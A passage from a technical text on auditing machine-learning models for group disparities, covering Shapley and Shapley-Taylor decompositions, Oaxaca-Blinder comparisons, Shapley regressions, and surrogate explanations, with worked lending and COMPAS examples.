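Averaging over people can also hide differences among them. In the admissions model of Kumar and colleagues, f = g + d − 2dg, the average components with men as the background sample are 2 for gender, 0 for department and 0 for the pair. But the pair's component is −4 for women who apply to one department and +4 for those who apply to the other. A table of averages alone would make gender appear to have the same effect in both departments, so the spread of each component among the people in group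 1 belongs in the table as well.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing whole distributions instead of averages. It defines equal treatment as a model having the same distribution of Shapley values in both groups, and tests for this by training a second model to predict a person's group from those values. In one of its examples, the output is the sum of two inputs. One group averages 2 on the first input and −2 on the second, and the other group has the reverse. The outputs have the same distribution in both groups, so the gap is zero, but with either group as background the average components are 4 and −4. The table is therefore worth making even when there is no gap.

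Comparing averages also misses differences in spread, which matter when a lender approves everyone below a cut-off. For linear models, *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) divides unfairness among the inputs, counting differences in variance as well as in means. Its formula needs extra cross-terms when inputs are correlated.

### A worked example

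Take the loan model from the previous section without its three-way term, and let g stand for membership of group 1 instead of a gap in employment:

F = 0.10 + 0.05g + 0.20d + 0.15gd

A lender that used race or sex this openly would probably be breaking the law, but the example keeps the arithmetic simple. In group 1, 60% of people have high debts, d, compared with 20% in group 0. The average predicted risk of default is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.36 in group 1 and 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.14 in group 0, so the gap is 0.22.

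With group 0 as the background sample, everything depends on four averages:

| | Debts as in group 0 (20%) | Debts as in group 1 (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored as group 0 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Scored as group 1 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

If the model scores the people in group 0 as members of group 1 and their debts stay the same, the average rises from 0.14 to 0.22, so the average component for g is 0.08. If they keep their group but take on the debts of group 1, the average also rises to 0.22, so the average component for d is 0.08 too. Both changes together raise the average from 0.14 to 0.36. This increase of 0.22 is 0.06 more than the sum of the separate changes, and the extra 0.06 is the average component for the pair.

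The same figures come from averaging over individual applicants in group 1:

| Applicants in group 1 | g | d | g and d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With high debts (60%) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Without (40%) | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The negative entries are for people who have fewer debts than the average member of group 0. Reading 0.08, 0.08 and 0.06 as direct and indirect effects of group membership in the world requires assumptions beyond those used in this calculation.

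### The same split in labour economics

Economists have divided gaps in this way since the 1970s. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition takes its name from two papers of 1973, by Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder, and researchers use it mostly to study differences in pay between men and women or between races. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, describes a version with three parts. The researcher fits a separate linear regression in each group. With x for the average of a predictor, a for the intercept and b for the slope, the difference between the groups' average outcomes is

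gap = (x₁ − x₀) b₀ + { (a₁ − a₀) + x₀ (b₁ − b₀) } + (x₁ − x₀)(b₁ − b₀)

The first term, the endowments effect, is the expected change in group 0's average if it had group 1's predictors. The term in braces, the coefficients effect, is the expected change if group 0 had group 1's coefficients. The last term is an interaction, which arises because the groups differ in both predictors and coefficients.

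In the loan example the intercepts are 0.10 for group 0 and 0.15 for group 1, the slopes are 0.20 and 0.35, and the averages of d are 0.2 and 0.6. The three parts are

endowments: 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08

coefficients: 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.08

interaction: 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06

These are the average components for d, for g and for the pair. The Shapley-Taylor index at k = 2, with group 0 as background, gives the three-part decomposition whenever group membership is an input and the model is linear within each group. With several predictors, each predictor's endowments term is its single component, and its interaction term is the component for its pair with g. The coefficients effect is not split by predictor and is the component for g.

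The index does not divide the coefficients effect among the predictors, which is an advantage. Many researchers do divide it, to find out, say, how much of a pay gap is due to different returns to education. But Jann points out that the result depends on where each predictor's scale has its zero, which is often arbitrary. Moving the zero transfers part of the coefficients effect between the intercept and the predictor, but leaves the endowments and interaction terms unchanged.

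Many studies that use the older method treat the part of a pay gap that the predictors do not explain as a measure of discrimination, but, as Jann stresses, that part also includes the effects of anything the researcher did not observe. An audit of a model's own outputs does not have this problem, because the auditor knows every input. A component for g then shows that the model uses group membership. An auditor who tries to explain repayment itself, rather than the model's predictions, does face the problem.

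Compared with the regressions, the index can handle nonlinear models and show interactions among the other inputs, not only those with g. For a simple model, it adds little to what labour economists could calculate fifty years ago. This similarity is reassuring, though, because much of what economists have learned about the weaknesses of their decomposition applies directly to the index.

### When the interaction changes sign

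The best known of these weaknesses is that the split depends on which group is the reference. Suppose the auditor makes group 1 the background sample and calculates components for the people in group 0. The starting point is now 0.36. Scoring group 1's applicants as members of group 0 lowers the average to 0.22, and so does giving them group 0's debts. Each change alone lowers the average by 0.14, but both together lower it by only 0.22, so the pair's component is +0.06. To describe the same gap as before, group 1 minus group 0, the auditor reverses all the signs and gets 0.14, 0.14 and −0.06.

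A background sample drawn from both groups, as in the SHAP tutorial, gives yet another answer. If each group makes up half of the sample, and the auditor averages the components in each group and subtracts, the result is 0.11, 0.11 and 0:

| Background sample | g | d | g and d | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Half and half | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Group 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

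The model, the applicants and the gap are the same in every row. With group 0 as background, an auditor might report that group membership and debts each account for 36% of the gap, and that their combination widens it. With group 1 as background, group membership and debts each account for 64%, and their combination appears to narrow the gap. From the mixed sample, a reader might conclude that the model has no interaction.

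The same thing happens with real data. Giesecke and Jann (2024), in *Decomposition Methods in the Social Sciences*, compare the wages of 2,642 men and 2,820 women using education and work experience. The gap in log wages is 0.205. From the women's point of view, endowments account for 0.074, coefficients for 0.115 and the interaction for +0.017. From the men's point of view, the figures are 0.090, 0.131 and −0.017. The interaction has a standard error of 0.013, so it may well be zero. Giesecke and Jann explain that women have a double disadvantage if men get higher returns on the things women have less of, which makes the interaction positive from the women's point of view and negative from the men's.

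With more than two inputs, changing the baseline can change the size of the pair's component as well as its sign. In the three-flag model of the previous section, the component for g and d was 0.19 when the baseline was an applicant with no flags. With a baseline of all three flags and the same sign convention, it is −0.23. The value changes because the index puts most weight near the baseline, where the third flag is now usually present.

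Ordinary Shapley values avoid the reversal. When the two groups are swapped, the average output for any set of known inputs becomes the old average for the complementary set. The Shapley value averages over all orders, and every order has a reverse, so only the sign of the gap changes. In the example, g and d each get 0.11 whichever group is the background. An auditor who needs one split that neither side can alter by choosing the background group could therefore report k = 1. But that report would not show that the model penalises debts more heavily in group 1, which may be the most important finding of the audit.

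It is probably better to report both directions and explain what each one measures. If the complaint is that members of group 1 get worse scores because of their group, 0.14 is the more relevant figure, because it is how much their average would fall if the model scored them as members of group 0. The other figure, 0.08, is how much group 0's average would rise if the model scored its members as group 1. An auditor can also report that high debts add 0.20 to the predicted risk in group 0 and 0.35 in group 1, a statement that does not depend on the background. The headline should avoid the words "worsens" and "softens".

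### When the model does not use group membership

Most lenders leave protected traits out of their models. The auditor can still explain the gap, because group labels are needed only to decide whose components to average and who goes into the background sample. But the table no longer has an entry for g or any pair that includes g. Two people with identical inputs get identical outputs, so the whole gap comes from differences between the two groups' input distributions.

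Suppose the two groups are equally large, the true risks of default follow the formula for F, and the lender trains a new model on debts alone. Its best prediction for each person is the average risk among people with the same debts, which is 0.45 for those with high debts and about 0.117 for the others. The average output is now 0.317 in group 1 and 0.183 in group 0, so the gap has shrunk from 0.22 to 0.133. The index assigns all of the remaining gap to debts.

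This accurately describes the new model, but debts now serve partly as a proxy for the missing trait. High debts raise the predicted risk by 0.333, although the true difference is 0.20 in group 0 and 0.35 in group 1. The figure is close to group 1's because three quarters of the people with high debts belong to that group. It also includes some of the extra risk that members of group 1 have regardless of their debts.

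A simulation in the SHAP tutorial shows how an auditor with access to the training data might detect this. The simulated records contain too few of the women's defaults and understate the women's job histories. The two errors offset each other, so the model's average outputs are about the same for men and women. The Shapley values show two opposite contributions, one from job history and one from a "brand X purchase score", which is correlated with sex but unrelated to default. When the tutorial adds sex to the inputs and retrains the model, the purchase score's contribution shifts to sex, while that of job history does not change. The tutorial concludes that the purchase score was only a proxy for errors in the default records.

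That conclusion is justified in a simulation, where the errors put into the data are known. With real data, a contribution that moves to sex could also come from an actual difference in default rates that the other inputs do not capture.

### Other ways to divide a gap

Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, use Shapley values in two stages. They first treat the groups as players and divide a performance measure, such as the true positive rate, between them. They then divide each group's share among the inputs and subtract one group's results from the other's. With two groups, the difference between the first-stage shares is the ordinary gap in the measure, so the new information comes from the second stage, which breaks that gap down by input.

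Their example is a classifier that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, using age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They look only at people who really earn that much and ask how often the classifier recognises them. The gap between men and women is 0.482 relative to a baseline rate of 0.5, or about 24 percentage points. The Shapley values divide it as follows:

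| Input | Share of the gap | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 21.5 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 14.1 |
| Education | 0.067 | 3.4 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −14.8 |

Education's share is not statistically significant. Marital status narrows the gap, because it does more to help the classifier find high earners among women than among men. Without this breakdown, an auditor might have guessed that marital status widened the gap, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues mention earlier work that identified it as the main source of unfairness.

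They repeat the analysis with four other rules for dividing the total, and count an input as a source of unfairness if the difference is significant under at least three of the five rules. Age, hours and marital status meet this criterion, but the sizes vary a good deal between rules. The share for age is 0.430 under the Shapley value and 0.817 under the equal surplus value, which is much faster to compute. Agreement among the rules is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the five is the average of these two.

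The study also tested an algorithm that adjusted the decisions to equalise error rates. After this correction, the gap fell to 0.047 and was no longer significant. Based on the published totals and the number of high earners in each group, the classifier correctly identified about 84% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women before the correction, and about 69% and 66% after it. The difference between these rates therefore shrank mostly because the classifier identified fewer high-earning men, which the breakdown by input does not show.

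The two-stage method has no terms for combinations of inputs, so it cannot show whether, say, long hours count for more among married people. An auditor could get these terms from the Shapley-Taylor index by restricting both the background sample and the other group to people who are actually high earners. The average components would then add up to the gap in true positive rates.

*How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2022) does include combinations. Its fairness influence functions use the fact that if a model making yes-or-no decisions approves a proportion p of a group, the variance of its decisions is p(1 − p), so p is the variance divided by 1 − p. A gap in approval rates is therefore a difference between two scaled variances. Global sensitivity analysis already has methods for dividing a variance among inputs and their combinations, and *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity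 Analysis* (2021) describes the link between fairness and sensitivity analysis more generally.

In the main illustration, a decision tree approves 69.5% of young applicants for health insurance and 16.5% of elderly ones, a gap of 0.53. Ghosh and colleagues attribute 0.355 of this gap to fitness, 0.098 to income and 0.055 to their interaction, with a small estimation error. When they lower the income threshold for less fit applicants, the gap nearly disappears and income's contribution changes to −0.388.

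These results look sensible, but variance within a group is not the same as a difference between groups. Suppose an insurer approves everyone who is both employed and fit. All of group 1 and half of group 0 are employed, and half of each group is fit, regardless of employment. The approval rates are 50% and 25%. The groups differ only in employment, and the Shapley-Taylor index with group 0 as background assigns the whole gap of 0.25 to it. The fairness influence functions also add up to 0.25, but they are −0.083 for employment, +0.417 for fitness and −0.083 for the pair. These values suggest dropping the fitness requirement, which would double the gap because the insurer would then approve all of group 1 and half of group 0.

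The paper notes that if a classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, both variances are zero, and so is every influence, even though the gap is as large as it can be. Ghosh and colleagues argue that group membership alone is responsible in such a case. But a classifier could produce the same result with a threshold on another input that happens to separate the groups completely.

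Ghosh and colleagues report that fairness influence functions recover the gap far more accurately than averaged Shapley values do. This seems to contradict the exact equation at the start of this section, probably because the two methods measured different outputs. For a logistic regression on census data, the reported error of the Shapley values is 2.751, which is impossible for an estimate of a difference between two approval rates, which cannot exceed 1. The Shapley values most likely explained log-odds. For decision trees, where this problem seems not to arise, the Shapley values had the smaller error on all four datasets.

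An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues provides better support for the influence functions. They removed one input at a time from logistic regressions by setting its coefficient to zero. The changes in the gap correlated more strongly with the influence functions than with the Shapley values, especially for the most influential inputs. So the insurance example above may be unusual, though it shows that the method can point in the wrong direction.

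Their analysis of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, shows that a list of only the largest influences can leave out much of the estimated total. A logistic regression predicted reoffending more often for non-Caucasian defendants, with a gap of 0.174. The estimated influences added up to 0.145. The largest was 0.100, for the number of prior offences, followed by −0.077 for sex and age together, though neither mattered much alone. The terms after the seven largest still added up to 0.096, about two thirds of the estimated total.

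### People in two groups at once

Ghosh and colleagues call the influence of a combination of inputs "intersectional". In most writing about discrimination, the word refers to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as Black women, and who may face a disadvantage that neither Black men nor white women share. An interaction between inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a disadvantage.

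Take a model that uses only debts, f = 0.10 + 0.20d, and has no interactions of any kind. Suppose that 60% of Black women have high debts, but only 20% of Black men, white women and white men. The average output is 0.22 for Black women and 0.14 for each of the other groups. The disadvantage of Black women exceeds the sum of the separate differences by race and sex:

0.22 − 0.14 − 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.08

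Every pair component is still zero, because the disadvantage comes from how debts are distributed, not from how the model combines its inputs. Conversely, a model might have a strong interaction between debts and irregular income, but if both are distributed the same way in all four groups, the interaction creates no gap between them.

Auditing one trait at a time would understate the problem. If the four groups are equally large, the gap between women and men is 0.04, and so is the gap between Black and white applicants. To find the full 0.08, the auditor has to treat Black women as a separate group and use one of the other groups as the background sample. The table then assigns the whole 0.08 to debts.

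With many protected traits, there are too many such groups to try them all. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the subgroup in which an input's importance differs most from its importance in the whole dataset. The paper calls the absolute difference the input's feature importance disparity. Importance can be a Shapley value or one of several other measures. In about half of the paper's tests, subgroups built from several traits had larger disparities on new data than subgroups built from a single trait.

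For a random forest trained on COMPAS, the search found that prior offences mattered much more in a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy there was only about 1% lower than overall, and its false positive rate about 1% higher. But a separate model for the subgroup reduced false positives by 7.5% and raised accuracy by 7%, so the original model had suited the subgroup badly despite the small gap in error rates.

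Feature importance disparities are more useful for deciding whom to compare than for explaining a difference. They do not add up to the subgroup gap, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a large disparity does not guarantee that the model is unfair to the subgroup. Once the search has found a subgroup, the auditor can treat it as group 1, use everyone else as the background sample, and calculate the average components, preferably on people whose data were not used in the search.

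## Shapley regressions: checking the components against outcomes

An average component of 0.08 for debts describes a lender's model. It doesn't show whether people with high debts default more often, or by how much. To find out, an auditor needs outcomes as well as queries to the model, but a lender has repayment records only for the people it lent to.

With outcomes in hand, the auditor can run a Shapley regression. Andreas Joseph (2019), in *Parametric inference with universal function approximators*, proposed the method in a Bank of England working paper and revised it in November 2024. It is an ordinary linear regression with the components in place of the raw inputs:

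outcome = φ₀ + β₁ × (component 1) + β₂ × (component 2) + … + error

Here φ₀ is the average output in the background sample. The researcher trains a model on one part of the data, calculates the components for people in another part, and regresses those people's outcomes on the components. The researcher doesn't have to specify the shape of a relation in advance, because each component already reflects any curve the model has learned. An auditor of a finished model can skip the training, but should use people whose records the lender did not train on.

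If β is 1, a one-unit rise in the component is associated with a one-unit rise in outcomes, on average, when the other components stay the same. A coefficient of 2 means that the model's response to this input is half as strong as it should be, and a coefficient of 0.5 means that it is twice as strong as it should be. If β is 0, the component has no linear relationship with outcomes once the other components are held fixed.

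Joseph tests each coefficient against both zero and one, and calls a component robust if the coefficient's confidence interval excludes zero and includes one. The interval must exclude zero because, in a least-squares regression, even a pure-noise input gets a Shapley coefficient of one by construction, but its interval will almost certainly include zero as well.

The coefficients don't measure a component's size or direction, since a component that hardly ever changes a prediction can still have a coefficient of one. Joseph therefore reports each coefficient next to the component's share, which is its average absolute value as a fraction of the total.

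### Outputs or outcomes on the left-hand side

If the auditor regresses the model's own output on all its components, the fit is perfect and every coefficient equals one, because by efficiency the components add up to the output minus φ₀. The same would be true of a model trained on random numbers, so the regression can catch a programming error in the calculation of the components but cannot test anything about the model or the world.

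With outcomes on the left, the coefficients can differ from one, and the regression tests what the model has learned about the world. It also connects the components to the gap in outcomes between two groups:

gap in outcomes = sum of { β × gap in the average component } + gap in the average error

The last term is the part of the outcome gap that the rescaled components do not account for.

### Splitting the data

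A flexible model can memorise part of the noise in its training data, and its components would then match those outcomes too well. This is why Joseph calculates the components and runs the regression on separate people, but separation alone is not enough. The model's error must also shrink fast enough as the training sample grows. If the error falls in proportion to (sample size)^(−ξ), the limit on the size of the test sample is

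test sample ≤ (training sample)^(2ξ)

With ξ = 1/2, the usual rate for a regression with a fixed number of coefficients, the test sample can be as large as the training sample. Machine-learning models usually converge more slowly. With ξ = 1/4, halving the error takes 16 times as much data, and a training sample of 10,000 allows a test sample of only 100.

The limit exists because a large test sample would produce a narrow interval around a coefficient that is still biased, and the test against one would fail. But a small test sample produces a wide interval, which can include one even when the bias is substantial, so an auditor who follows the rule should not take a pass as strong evidence. Joseph does not require the limit for tests against zero.

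Cross-fitting avoids wasting most of the data. The researcher divides the people into folds, trains the model on all folds but one, runs the regression on the fold left out, and repeats this for every fold. Joseph's formula gives 101 folds for 10,000 people and ξ = 1/4, so the researcher trains the model 101 times. In one version of the paper, the researcher then takes the median of the coefficients and of the interval limits, and doubles the stated error rate to allow for the random division into folds, so 95% intervals count as 90% intervals.

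The 2024 revision includes a bootstrap. In general, a bootstrap draws many new samples from the data with replacement, repeats the calculation on each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. The spread reflects only the steps that the researcher repeats, so repeating just the regression leaves out the uncertainty in the model. An auditor who can only query a deployed model cannot refit it, so the results apply to that particular model.

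### A simulation with a known answer

Joseph tried the method on artificial data from the formula

y = t + t·z₁ + z₁·z₂ + noise

Here t is a treatment that half of the people receive at random, and z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The noise's standard deviation is 10% of the signal's. Joseph trained a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on t, z₁ and z₂ without specifying the formula, at seven sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, with 25 datasets at each size. The background sample consisted of untreated people.

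At k = 2 there are six components. As the samples grew, the coefficients approached one for the three that correspond to terms in the formula: t, the pair t and z₁, and the pair z₁ and z₂. For the other three (z₁ alone, z₂ alone, and the pair t and z₂), the intervals mostly included zero and showed no trend. These three still accounted for some of the models' output in small samples, but their share shrank towards zero with more data.

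The three models learned at different speeds. The estimates of ξ were 0.33 for the support vector machine, 0.28 for the neural network and 0.25 for the random forest, so halving the error took roughly 8, 12 and 16 times as much data. Joseph also compared the true and learned components for t and z₁ person by person, in samples of 100 and 1,000. The support vector machine learned this interaction almost perfectly, while the random forest had difficulty because decision trees approximate smooth functions in steps. The interaction between z₁ and z₂ was somewhat harder for all the models, especially the forest. Nobody could have known this ranking in advance, because the support vector machine was the least stable of the three on data from a real field trial.

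This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, with independent inputs, no relevant variable missing, and little noise. The simulation also has a convenient baseline. Joseph describes the component for z₁ alone as spurious, which is correct when the background sample is untreated. But if the background sample included everyone, half of them treated, the true component for z₁ alone would be z₁/2, and its coefficient should approach one. So an input whose individual coefficient is zero may still matter to the outcome, but only in combinations that are absent at the chosen baseline.

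### What a coefficient of one shows

One of Joseph's theorems goes further than the simulation. It states that, for a model that converges to the truth, the components are unbiased if and only if every coefficient equals one. The "only if" part is plausible, but the "if" part fails in simple cases.

Suppose the truth is y = x + x² + noise, where x is a standard normal variable, and the model is a straight line. With plenty of data, the fitted model is x + 1, so its component is x. Regressing y on this component gives a coefficient of exactly one, because x² is uncorrelated with x. But the true component is x + x² − 1, which is 5 at x = 2 and 1 at x = −2. The model's component is 2 and −2 at those points, so it has the wrong sign at x = −2.

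Joseph could correctly reply that the theorem concerns flexible models, which would learn the curve given enough data. But that reply relies on the assumption that the model converges, and the coefficient adds nothing to that assumption. A coefficient of one cannot tell an auditor whether a particular model, trained on a finite sample, has converged.

Two kinds of error can also cancel. Suppose a model shrinks the true component to 0.8 of its size and adds independent noise. If the true component has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.16, the coefficient is

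0.8 / (0.8² + 0.16) = 1

The shrinkage alone would have raised the coefficient to 1.25, but the noise brings it back down. *Attenuated Heterogeneity in Fixed-Effects Causal Forests, and a Cross-Fitted Correction* (2026) describes the same combination of shrinkage and noise in a related regression, which rescales a forest's estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between people. The slope in that regression also depends on both, so it is not simply the inverse of the shrinkage.

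### When the inputs are correlated

Joseph's consistency proof assumes independent inputs. The paper says it uses conditional expectations, but its formula is the marginal value function. The two differ greatly when inputs are correlated.

In the earlier file, where the postcode is always a copy of the late-payment record, suppose one model uses only late payments and another uses only the postcode. They give the same output for every real applicant, so both can converge to the truth equally well. The only non-zero component belongs to late payments in the first model and to the postcode in the second. If the predictions are right, each of these components has a coefficient of one. With the same applicants and outcomes, one auditor could then report that the model has robustly learned from late payments, and another that it has robustly learned from the postcode. Both reports would be accurate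 about their own models, but the auditors could not use them to determine which input matters in the world.

*Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a less extreme example. The outcome is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical. A model that computes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃ predicts almost as well as the true formula, but its marginal component for x₁ is 1.5 times the true one and its component for x₂ is half the true one. As x₁ and x₂ become more alike, the model's predictions approach those of the true formula, but its components remain different.

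A Shapley regression can detect this in principle, since the coefficients should be 0.67 and 2, but in practice it may not. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each consist of a shared standard normal part plus separate noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcomes contain further noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 people, typical 95% intervals run from about 0.20 to 1.13 for the first coefficient and from 0.61 to 3.39 for the second. Both intervals exclude zero and include one, so both components count as robust. A 50% chance of detecting either error would require nearly 800 people.

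The conditional value function avoids the discrepancy between models. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if two models make almost the same predictions for real people, their conditional Shapley values are also almost the same. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) gives a matching result for explanations of bias between subgroups. But in the postcode example, the two inputs have identical conditional Shapley values for every applicant, so no regression can estimate separate coefficients for them.

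An auditor should check correlations between the inputs directly, because interaction components measure how the model combines its inputs rather than how those inputs are correlated among the people. Joseph suggests using the interaction components to check for dependence, on the grounds that if they are small, correlation between the inputs is probably of little concern for the single-input components. This check fails in the postcode example, where the pair's marginal component is 1 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0 although the inputs are completely dependent.

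Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, seek confidence intervals for the average absolute or squared Shapley value of an input in the true relation between inputs and outcomes, not just in one fitted model. Estimates of these averages from a fitted model are biased, and the bias disappears fast enough only if the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which they call unattainable. Joseph's shares are built from average absolute Shapley values, so the same concern applies to them.

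Whitehouse and colleagues offer a correction based on the model's residuals and other estimated quantities. It requires that mixing two real people's inputs produce combinations that are possible, and not too rare, in the real population. The postcode example violates this condition.

### A more modest reading

An auditor who gives up the claim that the components are unbiased can still use much of the method. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) treats a trained model's predictions as a fixed function, however good or bad, and regresses outcomes on them in new data. This gives the best linear predictor of the true effect based on those predictions. In one illustration, the true effect is the same for everyone, but a random forest still predicts variation, and the regression shrinks its estimates towards zero.

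An auditor can treat the components as fixed and read the coefficients as a test of calibration. A coefficient of one then means that, with the other components held constant, the outcome changes on average by as much as the component does. This test requires neither convergence nor independent inputs, though strong correlations still make the estimates imprecise. A wide interval should count as inconclusive. Joseph mentions an acceptable range of 0.9 to 1.1, and a stricter auditor could require the whole interval to lie inside it.

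Real coefficients can be far from both zero and one. Joseph and Buckmann (2023), in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, used nine economic series and past unemployment to predict changes in US unemployment a year ahead. On data from 1990 to 2019, the most accurate model, based on gradient-boosted trees, had an average error of 0.56 percentage points, compared with 0.65 for ordinary linear regression. These are some of its coefficients:

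| Component | Share | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.217 | 1.13 |
| S&P 500 | 0.191 | 0.94 |
| Consumption | 0.177 | 1.10 |
| Past unemployment | 0.175 | 1.44 |
| Business loans | 0.066 | 3.09 |
| Three-month treasury bill | 0.062 | 4.27 |
| M2 money supply | 0.016 | −8.47 |

The three largest components are close to calibrated. The model apparently reacted to the treasury-bill rate only about a quarter as strongly as it should have. But economic series tend to move together, so some of these coefficients may be compensating for others. In Joseph's theory, the true values can only be zero or one, so a coefficient of 4.27 indicates that the model had not finished learning.

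The money supply result shows a weakness of the test. Joseph tests only whether a coefficient is above zero, because the component already includes the direction of the effect. The p-value for the money supply was 1.000. In a one-sided test, a p-value so close to one means that the coefficient is significantly negative, so outcomes moved in the opposite direction to the component. An auditor would want to know this but could mistake the p-value for an absence of evidence, so a two-sided test is safer.

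Economists have also applied Shapley regressions to inflation, as in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025). An audit may involve many more components than these studies. Ten inputs at k = 2 give 55 coefficients, and about three would appear significant at the 5% level even if the model had learned nothing. Joseph reduces the number by combining the less interesting inputs into a single player called "others".

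### One regression per group

The remaining assumption is that no relevant variable is missing. Joseph treats missing information as extra noise, which is reasonable only if that information is unrelated to the inputs. The lender from the previous section violates this assumption because it trained its model on debts alone. Its predictions are correct on average for people with the same debts, so a Shapley regression on all applicants gives a coefficient of exactly one.

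Separate regressions in the two groups, each with its own intercept, reveal the problem. Each coefficient is the true effect of high debts in that group, divided by their effect in the model:

group 0: 0.20 / 0.333 = 0.60

group 1: 0.35 / 0.333 = 1.05

In group 0, the model's response to debts is two thirds too large. The model also overpredicts the average risk there by 0.043 and underpredicts it in group 1 by the same amount. The actual default rates of the two groups differ by 0.22. Debts, with a coefficient of one, account for 0.133 of this gap, and the other 0.087 is the difference between the groups' average errors.

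Regressions by group are probably the most useful form of the method for an audit, because they show where a model penalises a trait more than outcomes justify. They do not explain why. The coefficient of 0.60 could arise because the lender left out group membership, as it did here, or because one group's records contain errors. Small groups will also produce wide intervals.

### Short surrogates can misstate the gap

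The people affected by an audit may prefer a formula in the original inputs to a table of components. An auditor can produce one by regressing the model's output on a few raw inputs and selected products, such as debts times irregular income. This surrogate is not guaranteed to fit, whereas a regression on all the components fits by construction. If the auditor picks the wrong terms, or the model contains thresholds or high-order interactions, the formula does not accurately describe the model being audited.

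A surrogate can fit a model well overall and still understate the gap between groups. For example, the lender's original model uses group membership g. With two equally large groups, a surrogate fitted with only debts explains 89% of the variance in that model's output. But the surrogate shows a gap of 0.133 between the groups, while the model's gap is 0.22, so the surrogate misses 39% of the difference being audited.

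A theorem by Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, gives the size of this error:

surrogate's gap − model's gap = (surrogate's mean error in group 1) − (surrogate's mean error in group 0)

In the example, the mean errors are −0.043 and +0.043, and the surrogate leaves out the difference between them, −0.087. An auditor can calculate both mean errors from the same queries that produced the surrogate.

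Balagopalan and colleagues measured such errors in four datasets. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions to predict income, success in the bar exam, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then compared how well several kinds of surrogate imitated these models in different groups. One was LIME, which fits a separate linear model around each prediction, and another was a small decision tree for the whole dataset. For the neural networks, the average differences between groups, in percentage points, were:

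| Prediction (groups) | LIME: agreement | LIME: mean error | Tree: agreement | Tree: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (sex) | 20.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Bar exam (race) | 12.2 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Death in intensive care (sex) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reoffending (race) | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

"Agreement" is how often the surrogate's yes-or-no prediction matches the model's. In the bar exam data, LIME's agreement was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than overall. The group with the worst explanations was not always the smallest one.

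The agreement rate and the mean error can diverge widely. In the income data, LIME imitated the network much better for one sex than for the other, but its mean errors for the two sexes differed by only 0.8 points. By the theorem, LIME would barely misstate the subgroup gap, even though many of its individual explanations were wrong. Someone auditing a gap should therefore report the mean error in each group, while someone explaining individual decisions needs the agreement rate.

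Balagopalan and colleagues tried to repair the surrogates. When the model was a neural network, retraining LIME with more weight on the cases it got wrong reduced the differences in three of the four datasets but did not eliminate them. Training the decision tree on equal numbers of people from each group mostly did not help.

Because of efficiency, SHAP had no differences between groups when it used every input, and Shapley-Taylor components would have none either. The differences appeared when the explanation left out some inputs. A table of the ten largest components also leaves out terms, so its line for "all other terms" should give the average remainder in each group as well as the difference between them.

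*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) examines why LIME's explanations differ between subgroups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tests explanations of language classifiers on pairs of sentences that differ only in words such as "she" and "he", and finds differences in how faithful, complex and stable the explanations are. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of language models' explanations of their own decisions also varies by demographic group. These explanations are prose, with no terms that must add up to the output, so an auditor cannot check them by calculating a remainder.

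## The case that treatment interactions reveal causal channels

A Shapley regression can show that outcomes move with a component, but not why. Joseph goes further for treatments that only some people receive. In *From interpretability to inference*, the 2024 revision of the paper on Shapley regressions, Joseph argues that the interactions between a treatment and people's other traits show how its effect varies, and potentially through which channels it works.

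A randomised trial normally yields an average effect, which is of limited use to anyone who wants to try the treatment on different people. To find out whether the effect varies, researchers usually pick subgroups in advance or assume that it changes in a straight line. A flexible model can detect variation without doing either. Because the treatment was assigned at random, the differences that the model learns between treated and untreated people reflect the treatment. An idea about how a treatment works often implies who should benefit most. If a text works by appealing to readers' experience, for example, people with more experience should gain more from it. The data could contradict that prediction, so finding the predicted pattern is some evidence for the idea.

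### The treatment function

Let t be 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, let z stand for a person's other traits, and let f be a model of the outcome. The predicted effect of the treatment is

effect(z) = f(1, z) − f(0, z)

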